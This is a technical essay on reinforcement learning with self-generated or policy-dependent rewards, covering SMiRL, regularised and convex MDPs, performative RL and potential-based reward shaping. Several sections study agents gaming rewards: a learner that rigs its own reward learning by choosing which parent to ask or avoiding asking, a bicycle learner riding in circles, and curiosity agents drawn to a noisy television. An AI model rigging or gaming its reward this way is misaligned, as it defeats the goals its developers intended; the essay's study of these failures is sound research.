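The 2013 paper *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives a different reply in defense of the free energy principle, distinguishing the entropy of an agent's states from surprise under a particular model. Evolution and experience give animals prior expectations, such as not being hungry, and an animal with those expectations would find a dark room very surprising.

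SMiRL has almost no such expectations, but a developer can add them as pseudo-counts. Suppose A is the dark room, with 1 pseudo-count, and B is the outside world, with 20. Three steps in A now earn $-7.48$ and three in B earn $-0.14$. This solves the problem only because the developer decided that B is better and wrote that into the prior, so the reward now depends on a human judgement about the goal.

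A developer can also choose what the density model scores. In *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control*, Ovalle and Lucas (2020) trained an agent on Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird falls if it stops flapping. They fitted the density model to a signal that is 1 while the bird is in the game and 0 otherwise. Before it showed any skill, the agent survived for about 19 to 62 steps, so the signal was mostly 1 from the start and a 0 was surprising.

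Hugessen and colleagues instead let an algorithm choose, before each episode, whether to reward surprise or penalise it. The algorithm favours whichever choice moves the entropy further from that of an agent acting at random. They add the choice to the augmented state, so each choice has its own fixed reward. The agent reached the goal in the maze by seeking surprise and survived in Tetris by avoiding it. On a small map where the task was to catch butterflies, however, it learned to avoid them, because that changed the entropy just as much as catching them.

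### Why the policy's own weights don't fit in the state

The augmented state accounts for a density model that restarts in every episode, but not for SMiRL's image encoder, which keeps training across episodes. The policy's weights $\theta$ also change across episodes. One could formally add them to the state, since $\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is a fixed function of $s$, $\theta$ and $a$.

The transition probabilities would then have to describe how $\theta$ changes, so the learning algorithm, including its learning rate and choice of training questions, would become part of the environment. The weights could not be reset every episode without erasing what the model has learned, so a whole training run would become a single episode. Q-learning, which has to try every action in every state repeatedly, would need an enormous number of complete runs.

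Including $\theta$ in the state would also leave the policy nothing to decide, because the state would already determine the probability of each action. A decision problem would require a second policy, a controller that chooses the answers while the model's weights change in response. The controller's reward function is fixed and an optimal controller exists, but it would choose answers partly for their effect on the weight updates.

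For example, suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. In each round, the controller picks an answer and receives its log-probability as the reward, and then the model trains on that answer. The first answer is hard to learn, so each round of training on it closes only 10% of the gap between its probability and 1, while each round on the second answer closes half the gap.

| Rounds | Always the first answer | Always the second answer |
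|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.51 | −0.92 |
| 2 | −0.96 | −1.27 |
| 10 | −3.08 | −1.59 |

Although the model initially assigns the second answer a lower probability, the controller earns more over ten rounds by always picking it, because this quickly makes the model predictable. The usual policy-gradient update doesn't account for how the current answer affects later weights, so it doesn't solve this problem. A theorem about the controller would not apply to the model that developers train.

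### Learning processes that an agent can rig

Even when the theorems apply, the optimal policy may be one that nobody wants. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn a reward function while they maximise it, in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They call the learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change the reward function it learns on average. The process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines the reward function and the agent can only discover it. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.

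In one example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as the goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask.

If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under either goal, the child still asks her, for a total of 9 instead of 1, even though asking the father would have scored higher by both the banker's standard and the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that this can happen with any riggable process, after a suitable relabelling of its reward functions. An agent that maximises an unriggable reward never does this.

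They also trained Q-learning agents on a small grid containing the parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that asks neither parent assigns equal probability to both goals. They treat the mother's answer as correct and compare a standard agent with one whose goal is the answer the mother would give, whether or not the agent asks her.

| Parents' answers | Standard agent's behaviour | Its own estimate of its reward | Its reward under the correct goal | Comparison agent |
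|---|---|---|---|---|
| mother "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| both "doctor" | takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| all four combinations equally likely | asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second row, asking would settle on the less rewarding goal, so the agent avoids asking. The third row shows an unriggable process that the agent can still influence. Both parents are equally likely to say "banker", so the average goal doesn't depend on whom the agent asks, but the agent picks the convenient parent instead of the right one.

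In all these cases, the total reward is a fixed function of the episode's full history, so the standard theory applies once the state records that history. The agents' behaviour is optimal for the reward they were given. SMiRL's augmented state likewise makes the problem stationary, but the learner still influences which states the density model will reward.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the remedy with a reward written in an envelope. An agent cannot influence the reward if it was written an hour ago, but can rig it if it will be written an hour from now. Rewards from a frozen copy of a language model are like the first case, and rewards from the model's future weights are like the second. A third option is to use the reward that would have been written if nobody had switched the agent on. For a learned reward model, that means fitting it to data from a default policy instead of the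 policy in training, though it may then be inaccurate in situations the default policy never reaches.

### A classifier and a policy that learn together

The classifier in *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* learns across episodes, so it has the same problem as SMiRL's encoder. Li and colleagues describe an unstable loop. The classifier is inaccurate at first, so its rewards give the policy little information about where to look. The policy then collects uninformative glimpses, from which the classifier learns little.

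To analyse the noise, they compare the real classifier with an ideal one that gives the true digit the probability $p$ justified by the glimpses. The real classifier gives it $q=p+\delta$, where the error $\delta$ averages about zero. With a logarithmic reward, the resulting error in the reward has a mean of about $-\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]/(2p^2)$, to second order, and a variance of about $\mathrm{Var}(\delta)/p^2$, to leading order. Both are largest in magnitude when $p$ is small, as it is early in training.

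Suppose $\delta$ is $+0.05$ or $-0.05$ with equal probability. At $p=0.8$, the logarithmic reward is off by about 0.06 in either direction. At $p=0.1$, it is either 0.41 too high or 0.69 too low, and averages 0.14 too low. A reward linear in $q$ is off by 0.05 at both values of $p$ and is correct on average.

Li and colleagues therefore use the clipped linear reward, $\max(q-p_0,\,0)$, where $p_0$ is how often the label occurs. The glimpses come from an image of the true digit, so a good classifier should rarely assign that digit a lower probability after the glimpses than before them. Clipping treats such cases as noise. With ten equally common digits, the reward is 0.4 for $q=0.5$ and 0 for $q=0.04$.

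The experiments covered three tasks, with three seeds each: the digit task, a task in which a simulated robot walked round a table to count partly hidden objects, and a four-room maze in which an agent was rewarded for behaviours that a classifier could tell apart. The clipped linear reward gave the fastest training and the highest accuracy on digits and counting. In the maze, it did almost as well as DISDAIN, which needs a group of classifiers. Its agent reached every room, while the agent trained with the clipped logarithmic reward mostly stayed in the first.

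The maze task has 128 labels, so $p$ starts close to zero and the logarithmic reward is especially noisy. Clipping also had its largest effect there:

| Task | Effect of clipping the logarithmic reward | Effect of clipping the linear reward |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | almost none | 1% to 1.5% higher accuracy |
| Maze | about 1.5 more skills | about 23 more skills |
| Counting | about 3.5% lower accuracy | almost none |

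Another experiment isolated the effect of training the two models together. Li and colleagues fixed the reward by replacing the digit classifier with one from a finished run and not training it further. The logarithmic, clipped linear and accuracy-based rewards then performed about equally well. When the classifier trained alongside the policy, all three did worse, but the clipped linear reward's performance fell much less. Its advantage therefore comes from working better with a partly trained classifier, not from describing the task better. Using a finished classifier isn't a practical solution, because someone has to train it first.

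The linear reward lacks one theoretical advantage of the unclipped logarithmic reward. With the logarithmic reward, the policy and the classifier both increase the average of $\log q$, so small exact updates to either one cannot lower it. With the linear reward, the policy increases the average of $q$ while the classifier still increases the average of $\log q$, so an improvement in the classifier can lower the policy's reward. For example, suppose two images are equally common and the classifier gives their true digits probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If it moves to 0.45 for both, the average of $\log q$ rises from $-1.20$ to $-0.80$, but the average of $q$ falls from 0.5 to 0.45. In these experiments, the linear reward's lower noise mattered more than the lack of a shared objective.

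## Guarantees for rewards that change with the policy

An entropy bonus rewards a policy for spreading its probability over many actions, so the bonus changes whenever the policy does. Value iteration still finds an optimal policy with this bonus. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019) proved this for a broad family of policy-dependent terms in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*.

### Entropy bonuses and the Bellman operator

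Geist and colleagues subtract a function $\Omega$ of the action probabilities in each state, called a regulariser, and include it in the maximisation:

$$(\mathcal{T}_\Omega V)(s)=\max_{p}\Big\{\sum_a p(a)\,q(s,a)-\Omega(p)\Big\},\qquad q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s').$$

Here $p$ ranges over all probability distributions on the actions. For an entropy bonus, $\Omega(p)=\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$. The maximum is then $\log\sum_a e^{q(s,a)}$, reached when $p$ is the softmax of the action values.

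To see that $\mathcal{T}_\Omega$ is a contraction, take two guesses $V_1$ and $V_2$ and a state where the first gives the larger result. Let $p_1$ be the best distribution for $V_1$. Using $p_1$ for $V_2$ as well can only make the second result smaller, so

$$(\mathcal{T}_\Omega V_1)(s)-(\mathcal{T}_\Omega V_2)(s)\le\sum_a p_1(a)\big[q_1(s,a)-q_2(s,a)\big]\le\gamma\|V_1-V_2\|_\infty.$$

The term $\Omega(p_1)$ appears in both expressions and cancels, as the fixed reward did in the standard proof. It cancels because $\Omega$ depends only on the action probabilities in that state. A bonus for visiting rare states would not cancel, because it depends on what the policy does elsewhere.

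The proof doesn't use the shape of $\Omega$. Geist and colleagues assume that $\Omega$ is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, for a different result. Strong convexity ensures that only one distribution reaches the maximum, so there is a single optimal policy, and that this distribution changes smoothly with the action values. *Fast Regularized Policy Mirror Descent with One-Step TD Updates* (2026) uses the same contraction with a regulariser that is only convex, and *Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2021) has a version for action values.

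A log-likelihood reward for each action also fits this form, but with the opposite sign, so $\Omega(p)=-\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$, which is concave. The expression in braces is then convex in $p$ and reaches its maximum when all the probability is on one action. That action has probability 1 and log-likelihood 0, so $\mathcal{T}_\Omega$ is the ordinary Bellman operator. It is a contraction, but its fixed point is the optimal value for the task reward alone.

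The table compares the two terms in the earlier two-state problem, where staying earns 0.2 in A and 1 in B, switching earns 0, and $\gamma=0.9$. The values are for a learner that starts in A.

| Added term (weight 1) | Chance of switching in A | Chance of staying in B | Optimal value, term included | Task reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| entropy bonus | 0.60 | 0.83 | 11.16 | 5.94 |
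| log-likelihood reward | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

The entropy bonus lowers the task reward by 3.06. Geist and colleagues prove that this reduction is at most the range of $\Omega$ divided by $1-\gamma$, which is $0.69/0.1=6.9$ here.

The log-likelihood reward leaves the optimum unchanged but makes it harder for gradient methods to find. The policy that stays in both states is worth 2 from A, while switching in A would be worth 9. But moving a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability to switching changes the expected value of the step by about $7\varepsilon+\varepsilon\log\varepsilon-\varepsilon$, which is negative when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.0025. A gradient method that takes small steps from this policy therefore stays there, even though value iteration would find the better policy. Adding a KL penalty makes the combined regulariser strongly convex only if $\beta$ is above 1, the same threshold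 found earlier for a model rewarded for its own log-likelihood.

Geist and colleagues also cover a penalty for moving away from the previous round's policy, which means the regulariser changes each round. With a fixed task reward and exact calculations, the average shortfall from the best unpenalised policy over $K$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $1/K$. Successive penalties largely cancel when added up, so their total effect stays bounded.

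### Objectives that are concave in the occupancy measure

Some objectives, such as the entropy of the visited states, depend on how a policy divides its time among all the states, so a regulariser applied to each state separately cannot express them. This entropy is a concave function of the occupancy measure, and with fixed transitions the possible occupancy measures form a convex set. Every local maximum over occupancy measures is therefore a global maximum.

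No fixed reward can replace such an objective in general. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) proves this from the fact that every fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy. For example, if the objective is the entropy of a choice between two actions, the only optimum is to choose each with probability one half. A fixed reward makes this optimal only if both actions earn the same, but then every other policy is optimal too.

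Their solution is a game between a player that chooses rewards and a player that chooses policies. A concave objective $F$ can be written as

$$F(d)=\min_{r}\big\{r\cdot d-F_*(r)\big\},\qquad F_*(r)=\min_{d}\big\{r\cdot d-F(d)\big\},$$

where $r\cdot d$ is the expected reward of a policy with occupancy measure $d$. For any one choice of $r$, finding the best $d$ is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. One version of the method repeats three steps:

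1. Average the occupancy measures of all the policies so far.
2. Set the reward for each state and action to the derivative of $F$ at that average.
3. Find the best policy for this reward, holding the reward fixed.

The earlier learner with reward $-\log\pi(a)$ alternated forever between $(0.9,0.1)$ and $(0.1,0.9)$ because it computed each reward from its latest policy. The game instead computes each reward from the average of all policies so far. If the first policy is $(0.9,0.1)$, the best response is always to take the second action, which lowers the first action's average share to 0.45. The best response to that average is always to take the first action, which raises its share to 0.63. The next two responses bring the share to 0.475 and then 0.58, and after 101 rounds it is 0.504. The individual policies keep alternating, but their average approaches the optimum, $(0.5,0.5)$.

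Zahavy and colleagues prove that the averaged occupancy measure comes within a constant times $1/\sqrt K$ of the best possible value after $K$ rounds, if the rewards are bounded and both players use suitable algorithms. Entropy violates the boundedness condition because its derivative is infinite when a share is zero, but adding a small constant inside the logarithm fixes this. The developer then has to recover a policy from the averaged occupancy measure by dividing each action's share in a state by the state's total. Averaging the policies' action probabilities instead can give a worse policy, because the policies may visit a state at different rates.

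This guarantee doesn't cover the log-likelihood reward, whose expected value is convex in the occupancy measure. Zahavy and colleagues show that without concavity the game gives only an upper and a lower bound on the best value. With two possible answers, the game for this reward has a solution in which both answers get the same reward and the average policy is uniform. The bounds on the best expected log-likelihood are then $-0.69$ and $0$. The true best value is $0$, but the uniform policy's expected log-likelihood is $-0.69$, the lowest possible.

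Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this matters less for neural networks. Their method uses the derivative of the objective at the current policy as the reward, takes a small step, and recomputes the derivative. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta F(d^{\pi_\theta})=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\partial F}{\partial d(s,a)}\,\nabla_\theta d^{\pi_\theta}(s,a),$$

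which is the ordinary policy gradient with the reward held constant. A stop-gradient therefore causes no error when the reward is the derivative of the intended objective. This is true of the log-likelihood reward: the derivative of $\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\log\pi(a\mid s)$ with respect to $d(s,a)$ is exactly $\log\pi(a\mid s)$.

Common actor-critic methods, which train a policy together with an estimate of its value, already work by small local steps. Milosevic and Scherf conclude that these methods suit nonlinear objectives as well as they suit ordinary rewards, and that only Q-learning needs changes. But the two kinds of objective are comparable only because the search may end at a local optimum even with a fixed reward, since a neural network's parameters affect its occupancy measure in a complicated way. Their demonstration is also small, using a 5-by-5 grid on which two policies had to differ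 from each other while staying close to a given policy.

### Stable and optimal policies

The theory of performative reinforcement learning allows rewards and transitions to depend on the policy in other ways, without assuming that they come from a concave objective. Write $V^{\pi'}_{\pi}$ for the value of following $\pi'$ under the rewards and transitions that $\pi$ brings about. Mandal and colleagues define two kinds of solution:

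$$\pi_S\in\arg\max_{\pi'}V^{\pi'}_{\pi_S}\quad\text{(performatively stable)},\qquad \pi_P\in\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}_{\pi}\quad\text{(performatively optimal)}.$$

A policy is stable if no other policy would earn more under the rewards it produces. A stable policy may not be optimal, because another policy could earn more under its own rewards. In a two-action example, always taking $b$ is stable and earns 0.5, while the optimal policy earns 0.525.

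Repeated retraining is a natural way to look for a stable policy. The developer measures the current rewards and transitions, finds the best policy for them, deploys it, and measures again. If this process settles, the result is stable by definition. Mandal and colleagues prove that it does settle under two conditions, using occupancy measures that are not multiplied by $1-\gamma$. The first is sensitivity, which limits how fast the environment can change:

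$$\|r_d-r_{d'}\|_2\le\varepsilon_r\|d-d'\|_2,\qquad\|P_d-P_{d'}\|_2\le\varepsilon_p\|d-d'\|_2.$$

This condition alone ensures that a stable policy exists, but retraining might not find it. The second condition is a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|d\|_2^2$ in each round, with

$$\lambda>\frac{12\,S^{3/2}(2\varepsilon_r+5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4},$$

where $S$ is the number of states. The distance to the stable solution of the penalised problem then shrinks geometrically.

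The threshold is much higher than necessary. In the two-action example with $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon_r$ is 0.02 and $\varepsilon_p$ is 0, so the guarantee requires $\lambda$ to exceed 4,800. A penalty this large makes the policy almost exactly uniform, whatever the rewards. Solving the example directly shows that retraining converges for any $\lambda$ above 0.02. At $\lambda=0.01$, the policy can alternate forever between choosing $a$ with probability 1/2 and never choosing it.

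Mandal and colleagues saw similar failures in a simulated grid world, where one agent steered and others could override its moves. Over 1,000 rounds, retraining failed to converge when the penalty was too small or when the other agents reacted too sharply. They also bound how far the result falls short of a stable policy and of an optimal one for the unpenalised problem. Both bounds go to zero as the sensitivity does, so a stable policy is close to optimal only when the policy has little effect on its rewards and transitions.

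### A route to the optimal policy

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, aim for the optimal policy directly. They add an entropy bonus with weight $\lambda$ and make three assumptions:

- The rewards and transitions change at a limited rate with the policy, as in the sensitivity condition, but with the distance measured between action probabilities.
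- The derivatives of the rewards and transitions also change at a limited rate, at most $S_r$ for the rewards.
- Every policy spends at least a share $D>0$ of its discounted time in every state.

They first prove a version of gradient domination. It uses the full gradient, including the reward-gradient term, and depends on a number $\mu$. When the transitions do not respond to the policy, their formula simplifies to

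$$\mu=\frac{D\lambda}{1-\gamma}-\frac{S_r(1-\gamma)+4\varepsilon_r\sqrt{|A|}}{D^2(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. If $\mu\ge0$, any policy with a zero gradient in every allowed direction is performatively optimal for the objective with the entropy bonus. If $\mu$ is negative, such a policy can fall short by up to $|\mu|$ times the number of states. The entropy bonus therefore has to outweigh the effect of the changing rewards. When the transitions respond as well, another negative term appears that also grows with $\lambda$, so a larger bonus helps only if the transitions respond weakly enough.

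Computing the full gradient would require knowing how the environment reacts to each change in the policy. Chen and Huang instead estimate the gradient from the difference in value between two policies. They create the pair by shifting the action probabilities slightly in a random direction and in the opposite one, then evaluate each policy under its own rewards. This works because evaluating a single policy is still an ordinary problem. Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ evaluations, up to a logarithmic factor.

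The entropy bonus creates another difficulty because its gradient goes to infinity as an action's probability approaches zero. Chen and Huang prove that every policy with a zero gradient gives each action a probability of at least some $\pi_{\min} > 0$. They can therefore limit the search to policies that give each action a probability of at least $\pi_{\min}/3$, where the gradient is bounded.

In a simulation, their method reached higher values than repeated retraining, both with and without the entropy bonus. The condition on $\mu$ can still require a large bonus, such as $\lambda\ge11.3$ in the two-action example with $\gamma=0.9$. At $\lambda=11.3$, the optimal policy takes $a$ with probability 0.496 and earns 0.501 before the bonus. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In this example the objective is concave for every $\lambda\ge0$, so a zero gradient identifies the optimum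 even without a bonus.

### Applying the conditions to log-likelihood

The log-likelihood reward violates the sensitivity assumptions because its slope, $1/\pi$, has no upper limit. The reward also has no lower limit, but Chen and Huang assume rewards between 0 and 1.

Clipping the reward $\log \pi$ at $\log 0.01$ limits its slope with respect to $\pi$ to 100. This satisfies a sensitivity condition on action probabilities, but the slope jumps from 0 to 100 at $\pi = 0.01$, so Chen and Huang's smoothness assumption still fails. Replacing the reward with $\log(\pi+0.01)$ satisfies both conditions.

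The guarantee is still impractical when its assumptions are met this way. Take two possible answers to one prompt, the reward $\log(\pi+0.01)$ rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ close to 0. Then $\varepsilon_r$ is about 22 and $S_r$ about 2,170, so $\mu\ge0$ requires an entropy bonus of about 2,300. But a bonus of about 0.22 already makes the objective concave, because the logarithm has that weight after rescaling. With either bonus, the optimal policy is uniform, so the reward doesn't sharpen the model as intended.

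The alternative is to keep every probability at or above a fixed minimum. With a minimum of 0.01 for each of two answers, the highest expected log-likelihood is $-0.056$, reached at probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the minimum can be at most 0.00002, so the slope limit is at least 50,000.

Token-by-token generation also violates the assumption about visiting every state. A model that never starts an answer with a certain word never reaches any text that begins with it, so $D$ is 0. Giving every token a minimum probability makes $D$ positive but tiny, and the required $\lambda$ grows with $1/D^3$. Treating each answer as a single action avoids this problem, but then the minimum probability must be below one divided by the number of possible answers.

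### Mixtures of policies

Mandal drops the sensitivity assumption on rewards entirely by allowing mixtures of policies. At the start of each episode, the developer draws one policy from the mixture $m$, and the environment responds to that policy. The stability gap compares the mixture with the best single alternative:

$$\text{Gap}(m)=\max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim m}\big[V^{\pi'}_{\pi}\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim m}\big[V^{\pi}_{\pi}\big].$$

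The alternative $\pi'$ earns the rewards that the drawn policies bring about, not its own.

With the earlier reward of 1 for any answer that fewer than half of the samples agree with, a developer could use two policies equally often, one giving the first answer with probability 0.49 and the other with probability 0.51. Each earns 0.49 on average. Any alternative would earn 0.5 on average, so the gap is 0.01, even though the reward jumps between the two policies.

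To find such a mixture, Mandal uses an algorithm called Hedge. It starts with the uniform policy and, after each round $t$, multiplies the probability of each action by $e^{\eta Q_t(s,a)}$ and rescales, where $\eta$ is the step size and $Q_t$ contains the action values under the current policy's own rewards. The mixture consists of all $T$ policies in equal shares. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a suitable $\eta$,

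$$\text{Gap}(m)\le\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\log|A|}{2T}}+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_P}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_P$ bounds how far any policy can move the transition probabilities from a common reference. As the number of rounds grows, the first term goes to zero but the second remains.

The proof shows that the floor vanishes if only the reward depends on the policy. Hedge bounds the regret in each state for any bounded sequence of action values, however abruptly they change. The performance difference lemma then expresses the gap as a sum of these regrets, weighted by how often $\pi'$ visits each state. With fixed transitions, the weights are the same in every round, so the bounds for the individual states add up to a bound for the whole problem. If the transitions change, the weights change too, and this is the only source of the floor. Text generation has fixed transitions,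 so $\varepsilon_P=0$ and there is no floor.

Transitions that change with the policy are an obstacle. Mandal gives an example, generated with the AI model Fable 5, in which a learner must survive a series of steps to earn anything. Each step has two actions, and the safe one is whichever leaves the deployed policy worse off overall. With 10 steps, a 20% risk from the unsafe action and $\gamma=0.9$, every mixture has a gap of at least 0.22, where certain survival is worth 3.49. A weaker, local form of stability, which considers only first-order improvements, is still achievable however the environment responds.

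Mandal shows that when several policies learn at once in a shared environment, local and global stability can differ even if the transitions are fixed, because each policy's choices affect which states the others reach.

For a single model, the result covers majority-vote rewards directly, since they lie between 0 and 1. It also covers clipped log-likelihoods if the bound is multiplied by their range. With two answers in a one-step problem, 3,500 rounds bring the bound to 0.01 for majority votes and 0.046 for log-likelihoods clipped at $\log 0.01$. Long texts need far more rounds. With 50,000 tokens and $\gamma=0.99$, guaranteeing a gap of at most 1, on a scale up to 100, takes about 540 million. The theorem also assumes a separate update in every state, which a neural network with shared parameters cannot make.

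A small stability gap does not guarantee a high expected reward. Suppose Hedge trains a model with two possible answers on its own log-likelihood, starting from the uniform policy. Both answers earn the same reward, so Hedge multiplies their probabilities by equal factors, and after rescaling the policy is still uniform in every round. The stability gap is exactly zero because no alternative earns more under these rewards, but the uniform policy has the lowest expected log-likelihood of any policy.

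## Adding a self-generated reward to a task reward

Developers can also add a self-generated reward to a task reward, usually to speed up learning when the task reward is rare. The policy that maximises the sum may perform poorly on the task. Randløv and Alstrøm found this in 1998 when they rewarded a learner for steering a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for steering away. The learner rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

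Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with an example in which each move has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal brings the reward to 2 for a move forward and leaves it at −1 for a move back. Moving forward and then back therefore gains 1, so without discounting, repeating this forever earns more than reaching the goal.

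### Bonuses that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. Give every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add the discounted change in potential to the reward for each move:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The sum then has the same optimal policies as the task reward. In the bicycle example, potentials that rise by 3 with each position add 3 for a move forward and subtract 3 for a move back, so going back and forth still reduces the total reward by 2, as it did without a bonus.

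The proof adds up the bonuses over a whole run:

$$\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0).$$

The first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, the second subtracts it, and the same happens for every later state. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which no action can change. The same cancellation occurs from any other starting state $s$, so the bonus lowers the value of every action in $s$ by $\Phi(s)$ and the actions keep their ranking. This result requires either a task that never ends, with bounded potentials and $\gamma$ below 1, or a task with a single final state.

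A good potential makes learning much easier. In the two-state problem, where the optimal values are 9 for A and 10 for B, using these values as potentials changes the rewards as follows:

| Action | Task reward | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| stay in A | 0.2 | −0.7 |
| switch from A to B | 0 | 0 |
| stay in B | 1 | 0 |
| switch from B to A | 0 | −1.9 |

The best action in each state now has the highest immediate reward, so the learner no longer needs to look ahead. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with such a bonus makes the same updates as one that starts from different action values and gets no bonus. The potential therefore serves as an initial estimate of the action values.

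Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of bonus for single transitions is safe in every problem. A different bonus may still be harmless under further assumptions about a particular problem.

### The noisy television

Bonuses for novelty or prediction error usually don't cancel around a loop. A prediction error is never negative, so a learner can go round the loop repeatedly and collect the bonus each time. These bonuses also change during training, but that alone would not break the theorem, because Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that it still holds when potentials change over time.

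Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, use as a bonus the error of a model that learns to predict the next observation. The general form of this bonus is the surprise $-\log p(s'\mid s,a)$. They explain that even for a perfect model, the average surprise equals the entropy of the transition, so training removes the bonus where the next observation is predictable but not where it is random.

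For example, suppose a television switches among ten equally likely channels. Each switch produces a surprise of $\log 10=2.30$. If the bonus has a weight of 0.01 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, switching channels forever is worth 2.3, more than reaching a goal with a reward of 1.

Burda and colleagues tested adding a curiosity bonus to a task reward in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The learner started in the room furthest from the goal and earned a reward of 1 only for reaching it. It never found the goal with the task reward alone, but with the bonus added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

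They then put a television in the maze and gave the learner an extra action that changed the channel. This removed much of the bonus's benefit by drastically slowing learning for both versions they tried, although some long runs still learned to reach the goal consistently.

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) measured what the prediction model learned in a grid of 30 by 30 cells, half of which show new random patterns on every visit. The lowest possible average error on those patterns is about 7.07. After 35,000 steps, a learner rewarded for raw prediction error still had an average error of 7.11 on the predictable half. Rewarding improvement in prediction reduced that error to 2.94, since random patterns offer no lasting improvement.

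### Taking the bonus back

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, extend the theorem to potentials that depend on anything, including the whole training history. In an episode of $N$ steps, let $U_t$ be the discounted task return from step $t$ onwards. Adding $\gamma\Phi_{n+1}-\Phi_n$ at every step $n$ changes it to

$$U'_t=U_t+\gamma^{N-t}\Phi_N-\Phi_t.$$

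The optimal policies stay the same if the expected value of $\gamma^{N-t}\Phi_N-\Phi_t$ does not depend on the action at step $t$. Forbes and colleagues call this the boundary condition.

The log-likelihood under a frozen copy shows why the end of the episode matters. With $\gamma=1$, let the potential be the log-probability that the copy gives to the text so far. Adding a token $a$ changes the potential by $\log\pi_0(a\mid s)$, so every token's log-likelihood is a difference of potentials. Over a whole answer, these differences sum to $\log\pi_0(y\mid x)$, which varies between answers, so the boundary condition fails. In the bicycle example, all routes end at the same goal and so at the same potential.

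Forbes and colleagues restore the condition by paying each bonus $F_n$ as usual and taking all of them back at the last step:

$$F'_{N-1}=-\sum_{n=0}^{N-2}\gamma^{\,n+1-N}F_n.$$

If the first two steps of a three-step episode earn bonuses of 1 and 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the last step subtracts 1.79, so the discounted total is zero. From any later step, the discounted bonuses still to come add up to the negative of those already received, which the next action can't change. The proof assumes that no bonus depends on later actions.

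This correction can make a bonus useless for a language model. If the whole answer is one action, the first step is also the last, so the model gets no bonus. If each token is an action and $\gamma=1$, the bonuses for each answer add up to zero, so they don't affect an algorithm that scores whole answers, such as GRPO. The bonus can help only a method that estimates values step by step, because those estimates may reflect the early bonuses before they reflect the late correction.

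When bonuses are always positive, the correction is a large penalty that makes states near the end of an episode look bad. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a normalised version, which first subtracts the average bonus.

One experiment used DoorKey, a grid world in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal that gives a reward of 1. The agent also received a bonus for entering a state, equal to $\alpha$ divided by the number of visits to that state in the episode. This bonus can make stalling worthwhile because, with $\alpha=0.025$ and $\gamma=0.995$, a second visit adds 0.0125, while reaching the goal one step later reduces its discounted reward by at most 0.005.

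Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, add versions that take back each bonus after a fixed delay. The table gives the number of training steps, in millions, until the agent reliably reached the goal, and its average episode length afterwards. Episodes last at most 640 steps.

| Bonus | Training steps, $\alpha=0.005$, $\gamma=0.99$ | Episode length | Training steps, $\alpha=0.025$, $\gamma=0.995$ | Episode length |
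|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.95 | 35.9 | never | 634.8 |
| uncorrected | 1.46 | 37.3 | 6.07 | 62.0 |
| taken back at the end | 2.29 | 37.1 | never | 634.7 |
| taken back at the end, normalised | 1.67 | 36.4 | 1.26 | 51.2 |
| taken back after 10 steps, normalised | 1.85 | 36.8 | 1.19 | 38.0 |

The methods in the last three rows all guarantee that the shortest route remains optimal, but not that training will find it. In the second setting, one of these methods failed to learn the task, one learned routes of about 51 steps, and one learned routes of about 38.

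Results on a cliff-walking task were similar. With the uncorrected bonus from RND, the novelty reward used as a baseline for SMiRL, the agent never reached the goal. The normalised correction matched training without a bonus, but the unnormalised one failed.

Some methods have been wrongly claimed to preserve the optimum. Forbes and colleagues describe one from 2015 that converts any ordinary reward into potentials. Later work showed that it preserves the optimum only for the first action of a run.

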